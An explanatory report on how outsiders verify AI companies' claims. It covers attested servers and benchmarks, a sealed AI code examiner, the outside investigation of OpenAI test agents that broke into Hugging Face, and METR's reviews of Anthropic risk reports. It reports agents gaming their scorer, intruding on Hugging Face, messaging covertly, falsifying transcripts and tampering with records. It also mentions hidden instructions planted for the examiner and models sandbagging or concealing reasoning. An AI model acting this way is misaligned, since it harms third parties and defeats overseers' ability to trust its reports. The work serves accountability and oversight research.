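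Two faults concerned data that wasn't covered by the measurement, the fingerprint that the hardware takes of the software. The server loaded some configuration settings after the hardware had taken the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to make the server load extra code that copied messages. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain. The measurement also left out the tables that an operating system uses to identify its hardware. False tables could have given the host machine access to protected memory. Meta added a start-up program that verifies the tables, and tampering with them now changes the measurement.

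Another fault also came from trusting the party being checked. Old versions of AMD's security firmware have known weaknesses, so the phone has to check that the server's version is recent enough. It used to accept the version number that the firmware itself reported, which compromised firmware could have falsified. The phone now checks that number against a certificate signed by AMD.

The attestation also contained nothing that tied it to the current connection. An attacker who broke into one server once could have kept its attestation and keys and presented them from a fake server indefinitely. Meta now includes a random value from each connection in the attestation, so an old attestation no longer works.

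Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly addressed four. It deliberately left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and explained why in an appendix to the audit report. CyberInsider's statement that Meta addressed every issue doesn't match this count. Trail of Bits blames the faults on how Meta built and deployed the system rather than on trusted execution environments themselves, but expects other operators to repeat them. The fault found in Apple's service a few months later also involved data outside the measurement.

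AMD's technology doesn't fully protect against an attacker with physical access to the machine, so Meta had to add controls over which individual processors phones may trust. It has also published the identities of its authorised machines in external logs. A researcher can link the published code to a fingerprint in the log only if rebuilding the code produces an identical image. Meta has made progress on this, but Trail of Bits found that full reproducibility remained difficult.

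The two reviews were useful even though Meta paid for them, because Trail of Bits found eight serious faults before any user depended on the service. The reviews apply only to the versions the firms examined in 2025. If Meta changes the software, the log will show a new fingerprint, but someone will still have to examine the new version.

### Running a benchmark in sealed hardware

Operators also make claims about test scores, which are hard for outsiders to confirm. The operator doesn't want to hand over its model, and the tester doesn't want to hand over the questions because the operator could then train the model to answer them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose running the test on the model inside a trusted execution environment that neither side can look into.

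The sealed environment starts from a public software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. Its attestation covers both the image and the public key, so each side can check what it is dealing with before sending anything. The operator then encrypts the model with that key, and the tester does the same with the test's code and questions. Only the sealed environment can decrypt them. It runs the test in an isolated compartment, so that malicious code in the model or the test can't interfere with the rest, and releases a single overall score, R. The hardware is meant to sign a statement that ties together four items:

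- the measurement of the software image
- H(model)
- H(test code and questions)
- R

The environment publishes this statement in a transparency log. Outsiders learn the score but see only fingerprints of the model and the test. A regulator agrees on the test with the tester beforehand and can judge whether it is sensible.

The protocol also guards against an operator that has one model tested and then serves another. When a user sends a prompt, a sealed environment loads the model, compares its fingerprint with the one in the published statement, and shuts down if they differ. The user receives the response with a new attestation linking the model, the prompt, the response and the score. A user who gets a harmful answer could show it to a regulator as evidence that the test missed something.

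#### The prototype and its overhead

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with its numbers compressed to 4 bits to save memory. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of documents) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they also ran the model on ordinary processors without a sealed environment, and an uncompressed version on a GPU. Prices are per 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

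| Set-up | Price | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed environment, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No seal, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No seal, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No seal, GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

By the paper's own prices, the sealed environment cost about 48 times as much as a GPU, and it was about 110 times slower. The paper gives the overhead as 2.2 times the cost of ordinary processors and 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but the second figure is actually the cost ratio between an unsealed processor and the GPU.

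Most of that difference comes from running a language model without a GPU, because Amazon's enclaves didn't support GPUs. With the same number of cores, the seal reduced speed by only about 10%. It doubled the hourly price because the researchers had to rent a larger machine, part of which had to stay outside the sealed area. They estimate that GPUs with built-in sealing could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they didn't measure this. Apple and Meta already run AI services on such GPUs, so the obstacle is smaller than it was for the prototype.

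#### What the attested score establishes

A valid attestation shows that a particular model received a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test measures safety well or that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sealing the test doesn't prevent that.

The tested model may also differ from the one people use. Because large models may not fit in the sealed environment, the protocol lets an operator compress a model, test the compressed version, and offer the original to users. An attestation proves that the compressed version came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model did worse on MMLU, although it also ran with a different limit on text length. The rates of toxic answers were close, at 2.4% for the compressed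 model and 2.6% for the original.

Everyone involved must also trust the hardware maker, which is Amazon for the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false score harder to produce but increases the risk of a leak, since a flaw in any of the machines could expose the model and the questions.

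### An AI examiner in sealed hardware

Many claims can't be reduced to a score. For example, an outsider may want to know whether a company's private code contains the safeguards the company has described in public. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes letting an AI model inside a trusted execution environment read the code and answer questions about it. Despite the paper's title, the model is an analyst rather than a witness, because it studies files after their owner has written them.

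The protocol has three participants: the owner of the files, an outside questioner, and the sealed AI examiner.

1. The owner signs a ticket that sets the limits of the session, for example 40 questions and 50 file requests per question.
2. The examiner starts in the sealed environment and sends an attestation of its software. Its source code is public, so the owner and the questioner can both check that they are dealing with the agreed program.
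3. The owner computes a fingerprint of every file and gives the examiner a signed list of them.
4. The questioner's own AI system breaks a broad question, such as whether the code implements a published design, into narrow ones and sends them to the examiner.
5. The examiner lists, searches and reads files to find the answer. If a file doesn't match its fingerprint on the list, it ends the session.
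6. The examiner answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", with no explanation. The owner countersigns the answer, and the questioner receives a signed certificate of it.

The examiner and the owner both keep a hash chain of their exchanges. It begins with the list of files and the ticket, and each later step adds a request q and its reply a:

- h0 = H(file list, ticket)
- h1 = H(h0, q1, a1)
- h2 = H(h1, q2, a2)

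The owner therefore can't change a file during the session or later deny having shown it. The examiner also writes a full account of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the owner can read it.

Restricting each answer to one of four choices protects the owner's secrets. Each answer then carries at most 2 bits of information, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, whereas a typical encryption key has 256. The limit applies to each session, so an owner who allows several sessions with the same questioner can reveal more.

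#### Experiments on 21 codebases

Rowstron tested the method on 21 computer science papers whose code is public, treating the code as private. For each paper, the system had to answer five broad questions: whether the code implements the paper, whether the paper's results come from the code, whether the code is complete and tested, whether it is production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography is correct. Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes.

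These experiments tested the examiner's judgement but not the sealed environment it is meant to run in. Rowstron's computer lacked the necessary hardware, so he emulated both the trusted execution environment and its attestation. The examiner used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model that ran on outside servers, so any private code would have left the sealed environment. A small model could have run inside it, but Rowstron considered the large commercial models significantly better at the task.

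The system did well on the two questions about the match between paper and code. It found that 18 of the 21 codebases implemented their paper and that 19 had produced the paper's results. Rowstron inspected the five unexpected answers and thought them correct. When he gave the system a randomly chosen wrong paper for each codebase, it answered "no" to both questions every time. This test was easy because the wrong papers described different systems. In a harder case, the system compared its own code with a draft of *Agentic Witnessing* and found that Rowstron had not yet programmed the draft's limits on the number of questions.

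The other three questions concern only the code, so their answers should not have depended on which paper the system received. Yet 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. He reports less than 20%, which fits only if the answers to the two questions about the paper are also counted. He thinks the changed answers were mostly borderline cases, and suggests that the system could report probabilities instead of a single word.

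Rowstron also gave the papers and code to Gemini CLI, a programming tool with full access to the files. It agreed with every answer about whether the code matched the paper, but objected to 11 of the other answers or the reasons given for them. In one codebase that the system had called complete, Gemini CLI found that the source files were empty skeletons. In another, it could not find the security flaws that the system had reported in cryptographic code. Rowstron didn't check every statement by hand, and Gemini CLI appears to have used the same Gemini model as the examiner, so the two may have missed the same errors.

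Attestation can't correct these errors. It would show that the agreed examiner read the listed files and gave a particular answer, but a wrong answer would carry an equally valid signature. The questioner can't easily spot the mistake, because the reasoning behind the answer is encrypted.

#### Misleading the examiner

An owner could also hide instructions in the files to influence the examiner, such as a comment telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron doesn't claim to prevent this, since the examiner has to read the files to do its work. He relies on the hash chain to preserve signed evidence of the attempt, which could expose the owner in a later legal dispute. But the owner keeps that evidence, and a questioner who received a clean result might never have a reason to ask for it. Rowstron suggests asking the examiner whether the files contain such instructions, but an examiner that has already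 followed them may give a false answer.

A company could deceive the examiner more simply by supplying the wrong files. The signed list establishes which files the examiner could read, but doesn't show that the list is complete or that the company uses this code in its service. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that every important record state what it covers, what it leaves out, and whether the observation finished. They cite a register of 3,413 web addresses, 82 of which had to be excluded because the software might have read only part of the page. A fingerprint of half a page can be correct, signed and attested, and still mislead someone who thinks it covers the whole page. For private code, a questioner would also need to link the examined files to the measurement of the running service, which requires the reproducible builds that Meta found difficult.

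## When outsiders review a company's own account of events

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a full account of the incident on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, published a separate report on the agents' behaviour. It was based mostly on records that OpenAI gave them. But Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack, and had described it publicly before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

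### How the two companies connected their records

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions but did not know which AI model had carried them out.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. It found Hugging Face credentials while investigating and asked Hugging Face to replace them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably behind the attack, informed Hugging Face and began containing them. It announced this publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

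Until then, Hugging Face had a record of the attack but did not know its source, and OpenAI had records of the agents but had not connected them to the attack. The credentials appeared in both companies' investigations and linked the agents to the attack.

Hugging Face was a witness outside OpenAI's control, although nobody had appointed it. It kept logs to protect its own systems, so it could confirm only what happened there. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs the agents had left in a code sandbox outside its network, and matched them with its own platform logs. The platform logs are stronger evidence because the agents could have tampered with what they left in the sandbox. The timeline includes only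 the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

The disclosure of 16 July is especially useful to anyone who distrusts OpenAI, because Hugging Face wrote it before either company knew of the connection. The two companies could not have agreed on a story by then, though they worked together later. Hugging Face also had its own interests, since a company that has just lost data may prefer to describe the loss as small.

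### Six days inside OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the outside investigation worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

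The agreement limited the work to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. They also could not examine whether the agents had attacked other targets for unrelated reasons, or how their training had produced the behaviour.

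OpenAI also set the period the review covered, from 26 June to 13 July. Its technical report describes relevant events outside those dates. Agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May, and some targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure after the attack on Hugging Face.

An important warning came within the period, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and OpenAI's responders traced it to agents that were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to such early signals, but the public knows about them from OpenAI. Such an admission is more credible than a claim in the company's favour, but it doesn't establish whether there were other warnings, and the investigators' remit did not cover OpenAI's response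 to warnings.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the finished report, but it agreed in advance that the authors could describe the scope and terms of their work. It let them quote only thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They state on the title page that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

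The authors also disclose a pressure that did not come from a contract. They knew that a report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but the pressure is still worth bearing in mind because METR depends on good relations with the companies it examines.

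### Testing whether the records were complete

OpenAI gave the investigators two main records. One was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The investigators could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the internal research model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

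During the first visit, the reviewers received about 280 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They doubted that this selection was complete, so on the second visit they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could trace only three of those. OpenAI later traced six of the fifteen, then ran a larger test, which suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

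Earlier in August the investigators had asked for broader data but offered to publish without it if the report stated the gaps. OpenAI had accepted, saying a complete set would take substantially longer to assemble. After the test it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. OpenAI had found them with a simple text search for every agent that had used the main message board during the period. This method gave OpenAI much less room to choose which transcripts to supply than a search for signs of the intrusion would have.

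The investigators repeated the test on the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts. Out of 100 random messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six to a probable author, but could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is slightly stronger than the sample supports, since one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 94.5%. Many transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, so the investigators estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

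This test caught a serious gap before publication, but it compared one of OpenAI's records with another. An agent missing from both the board and the transcripts would not have shown up. The result is reassuring to a reader who thinks OpenAI might have overlooked something, but one who thinks it might have withheld something is in the same position as the customer in Zhao's email case who distrusts every log. To check for withholding, reviewers could take a random sample of the actions recorded in Hugging Face's logs and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts.

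### What the investigators found

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

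The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so some agents had impossible tasks. Many agents looked for ways to trick the program that scored them, and that search led to the attack.

The evidence for these findings varies in how far it depends on OpenAI:

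| Finding | Records behind it | Check from outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | Both companies' records | Hugging Face's logs |
| Agents lost access on 13 July | OpenAI's transcripts | Hugging Face reports cutting them off that day |
| About 1,200 agents used the board | OpenAI's transcripts and board copy | None |
| They posted over 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI's board copy | None |
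| About 700 joined the attack | OpenAI's transcripts | Hugging Face's logs show the attack, but its published figures count actions rather than agents |
| They mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked | The agents' reasoning in OpenAI's transcripts | None |

The best-known numbers are therefore based only on OpenAI's records. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate them, since they make the incident look worse. It would have had more reason to understate them, and no outside record rules that out.

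#### Records that the agents could change

The investigators also had to consider whether the agents had falsified the records. Many agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter them. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, an agent had planted a false result. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and in the reasoning they saw, the agents were targeting the scorer rather than human readers. The investigators couldn't rule out subtler changes.

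The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, and OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but found no attempt that succeeded. They thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the board, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy was made. If OpenAI had given an outside party a fingerprint of the board on 13 July, the investigators could have detected any later change.

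#### An AI model as assistant investigator

Three people could not read all the transcripts, which numbered more than a thousand and were often millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these automated searches.

The model overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked samples by hand but expected that other errors remained. They also couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific sign of it. A model from another company would at least not have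 had the same developer as the agents it was judging.

### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI read drafts of the outside report and drew on the investigation when writing its own report. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their remit did not include confirming its claims. The two accounts still differ on several points.

OpenAI writes that the agents expected Hugging Face to hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents cared more about how the scorer worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's report also discusses models that game their scores, so the two accounts differ partly in emphasis, but the difference affects whether a reader sees the attack mainly as excessive persistence or as an attempt to cheat. The evidence is in the agents' reasoning, and *OpenAI Offers Straight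 Laced Postmortem*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of it.

The reports also give different numbers for the Hugging Face credentials that an agent found on 10 July. OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. Hugging Face could settle this from its own records.

A third difference concerns evidence from before the attack. After an outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the service that agents had been using as a message board. Wijk and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, the replacement erased all the earlier messages, but OpenAI's technical report says the company preserved the old service's storage. Both can be true if the new service started empty and the old data survived elsewhere, in which case someone could still examine the earlier messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before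 the replacement.

The reported damage grew over time. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and warned that its assessment was unfinished. OpenAI reported in August that the agents had also downloaded four private code repositories.

Accounts differ even on the period the investigation covered. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) gives the same period in Redwood's summary of the report. The full report gives 26 June as the agreed start of the period and dates nearly all the transcripts to 7 July or later.

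### Reviewing a risk assessment before any harm

METR has also reviewed companies' accounts of risks that have not led to harm. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had deployed that summer. It concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that a model would act on harmful aims of its own and thereby contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

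METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) began on 20 August, and METR assessed a last version of the report on 26 October. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence about the model's abilities. METR could also use its own earlier measurements of the length of tasks that Claude models can complete. These measurements were the closest thing to an independent record, because no incident had occurred and so there was no victim who could supply logs.

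Early in the process, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one. METR asked Anthropic to make the document available to its staff so that they could see what the company had told METR. METR also arranged private interviews with employees who had not seen the answers, but it had conducted only one by the time of publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency.

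One answer on the checklist turned out to be doubtful. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts, which makes its reasoning less useful for detecting misconduct. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. METR had no evidence that this was wrong, but when it asked for details, Anthropic looked again at its records, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

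#### Redactions and disagreements

Anthropic removed some details of how it trains its models, filters their training data and conducts internal research. It marked each removal in the public report. METR compared the public report with the unredacted version and thought the removals were justified. It asked Anthropic to summarise some of the missing information about differences between models, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared. METR could not verify all of that information, which included estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

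METR agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a harmful aim might not be a complex task, because a model could learn in training not to mention it. METR also thought that the model might recognise when Anthropic was testing it and behave better. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic addressed many of METR's objections, the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

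Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication under a confidentiality agreement. It made no changes.

### Later reviews of Anthropic's reports

In early 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes five redacted passages, none of which had a large influence on its conclusions. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of the review. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. It published reviews of both versions and recommends the review of the original, which shows the problems that existed before the corrections (METR, 2026).

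By asking questions, METR also learned of weaknesses that the public report did not show. Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments on the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. The disclosure made the model look slightly less dangerous, but it made METR more suspicious of the other experiments.

Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, in which none of 16 participants thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. At first, three had thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR did not know how the follow-up had worked and worried that it had pressured them. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident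 in this because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it reviewed the part of another Anthropic report that deals with AI models automating research. Anthropic had again cited a survey, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR found the evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence published since the model's release, including METR's own tests. An operator's claim can be true even when the operator has not adequately supported it, and a reader who sees only that METR agreed would not know that this had happened here.

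### The case for and against invited reviews

Reviews of incidents and reviews of risk assessments both start from an account the operator wrote or records it supplied. An incident reviewer has specific events to reconstruct, and sometimes a victim with separate logs. A risk assessment concerns events that may never happen, so its reviewer mostly judges arguments and experiments. But reviewing a risk assessment can lead the company to correct a mistake before anyone relies on it, whereas an incident review comes too late for people the incident has already harmed.

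Invited reviews can be fast. METR and Redwood published four weeks after reaching an agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months, and narrower ones can establish basic facts sooner. A company may also show an invited specialist material it would never publish. Expertise mattered in both cases, because a less experienced reviewer might not have traced messages to their authors or asked how training had affected the model's reasoning.

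The main objection is that the company decides what the reviewer can see. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts covered less than a third of the relevant activity, apparently without any intention to mislead. The investigators discovered the gap because they could compare the selection with the whole message board, and they got the missing transcripts because OpenAI agreed to supply them. If OpenAI had refused, they could only have reported the gap.

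Companies can also control what the reviewer publishes. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the Opus 4.6 review. It did not, and METR had permission to say publicly that the review was under way, so a veto would have attracted attention. METR wants to limit companies to redactions in future. The companies that took part in METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the industry-wide report, but METR cautions that it did not design that project to provide robust accountability.

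Delay also makes evidence worse. By the time the investigators arrived at OpenAI, the main model was unavailable, many transcripts had gaps, and the agents had had a chance to interfere with the board. An assessor with ongoing access to the company could have asked about the 27 June alert before the attack began.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the NTSB, the United States agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested that the law might have to require this after serious incidents. Compulsory access would prevent a company from withholding its records, but investigators still could not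 recover records that nobody had kept.

For now, a review happens only if someone chooses to ask for it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) notes that a trust with a role in governing Anthropic had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

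## Auditing a whole AI company

The reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic each covered one incident or one risk assessment. A company can do well on the part that outsiders examine and still run serious risks elsewhere, for instance with a model that only its staff use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues therefore propose auditing the whole company. Outside auditors would verify the safety and security claims of a developer of frontier (most advanced) AI and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

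Brundage and colleagues want to prevent what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about its overall risk. They describe four causes:

- A developer runs many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the best-known model may miss a riskier one.
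- Settings change after the audit. A new tool or a looser filter can make a system more dangerous even if the model stays the same.
- Safe parts can form an unsafe whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when a program chains many of its actions together.
- Security varies within a company. A developer may protect its public service well but store its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, less carefully. A thief could then run the model without the public service's safeguards.

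The Hugging Face incident illustrates the first cause, since an audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have left out the internal research model behind most of the attack.

An auditor of the whole company would examine its models and their safeguards, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning how it makes decisions and who is responsible for them. Records of computing power can reveal a training run the company did not mention. Knowing who wrote a document and what incentives the writer had helps the auditor decide how far to trust it.

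### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find honest mistakes but are unlikely to expose deliberate deception, which AAL-3 and AAL-4 also address.

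| Level | Duration | How the auditor treats the company's statements | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Takes them largely at face value | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Uses them as a guide, but relies mainly on direct evidence | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Verifies every important part directly | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
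| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Allows for active attempts to deceive | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

#### AAL-1

The auditor examines one AI system, mostly by sending it requests and reading its answers. The company provides several versions of the model, shows the model's chain of thought, and lets the auditor switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It also supplies an outline of its safeguards, an organisation chart and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards, and interviews key staff about who is responsible for what.

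This kind of evaluation can reveal abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of the safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It can't detect practices that differ from the documents or systems that the company hasn't disclosed. For example, the auditor may conclude that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. As in an accountant's limited assurance work, the auditor reports only what they did not find. The conclusion goes out of date quickly and applies to the company's processes only as far as they concern that system. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions would not call this work an audit.

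When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received the final model and a version without guardrails, along with the model's unedited chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about its key claims. This resembles the system access at AAL-1, although METR does not assign its work a level. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft, but they want controls that keep the company from influencing the conclusions.

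#### AAL-2

The auditor sees some of the internal workings of the main systems and can remove every safeguard to examine it. The company provides samples of its training and testing logs, part of the training data, records of how it allocated computing power, and information about past incidents. It also provides its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. The auditor interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product teams to learn whether they follow the written procedures.

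Much of the added confidence comes from repeating work the company has already done. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, looks for signs that the model deliberately underperformed, and checks that the model being audited is the one the public uses. The auditor might then conclude that the test results are reproducible and that the company followed its release procedure for this model.

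An auditor at this level can detect negligence and cherry-picked results. But the auditor's conclusion depends on the samples being representative and the company not actively deceiving anyone. Samples can be unrepresentative even without active deception, as apparently happened with OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for METR and Redwood.

#### AAL-3

A lead auditor works with the company for several years and brings in specialists as needed. The auditors have full access to all models, may examine any system or decision, and can continuously read internal communications about safety and security. They review major decisions as the company makes them. If the company changes something important, its certificate automatically becomes invalid.

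These auditors could conclude that the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Like the claim about emails in March, this conclusion requires a complete record, in this case of how the company uses its computing power (compute accounting). Even with this record, the conclusion depends on the monitoring tools working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical reader would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

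The independence rules are also stricter. Someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself.

#### AAL-4

The auditors assume that a company with large resources will try to cheat. Several separately chosen teams examine everything, and they share no tools or suppliers, so that they don't all fail together. They inspect buildings at short notice, use attestation and tamper-evident logs, and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power, and specialists attack the verification methods to find weaknesses.

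Even allowing for attempts at evasion, auditors could conclude that a company has kept to agreed limits on training a model for dangerous abilities. They could still miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in a well-studied encryption method. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control, where each side may have strong reasons to deceive the other.

#### Recommendations

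Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The second group could include, for example, any company that had produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best available. They leave open who should eventually need the higher levels, partly because deeper audits cost much more. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible in January 2026, and their dates for both depended on large investments starting soon.

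They propose that an auditor should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without an adequate reason. Where Zhao's rule would return only "undecidable", an adverse inference would count the withholding of a record against the operator. It would not help if the auditor never learned that the record existed.

### Repeating a company's test or designing a new one

An auditor can check how a company reached its conclusion or test the same claim another way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls the first approach confirmation and the second robustness. The Forum is an industry body of frontier AI developers, so its report describes outside assessment largely as those companies practise it.

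A developer might claim that its model cannot meaningfully assist with making biological weapons. In a hypothetical test, the developer asks the model 100 questions about laboratory procedures, having decided beforehand that 50 correct answers would be a cause for concern, and counts 46. The Forum describes the kinds of check that an assessor could make on such a claim.

To confirm the developer's assessment, the assessor could proceed as follows:

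1. Rerun the questions with the same prompts and scoring. A new score of 53 would suggest that the original result depended on chance or on details of the set-up. Because models don't always give the same answer, the assessor would need several runs to be sure.
2. Review the method. The questions should cover the steps that experts think are hardest for someone trying to build a weapon. If they mostly cover general microbiology, the score says little about the claim.
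3. Review the whole argument. Even a reliable score of 46 may not justify the word "cannot", because the developer might have tested factual knowledge but not whether the model can plan a project of many steps.

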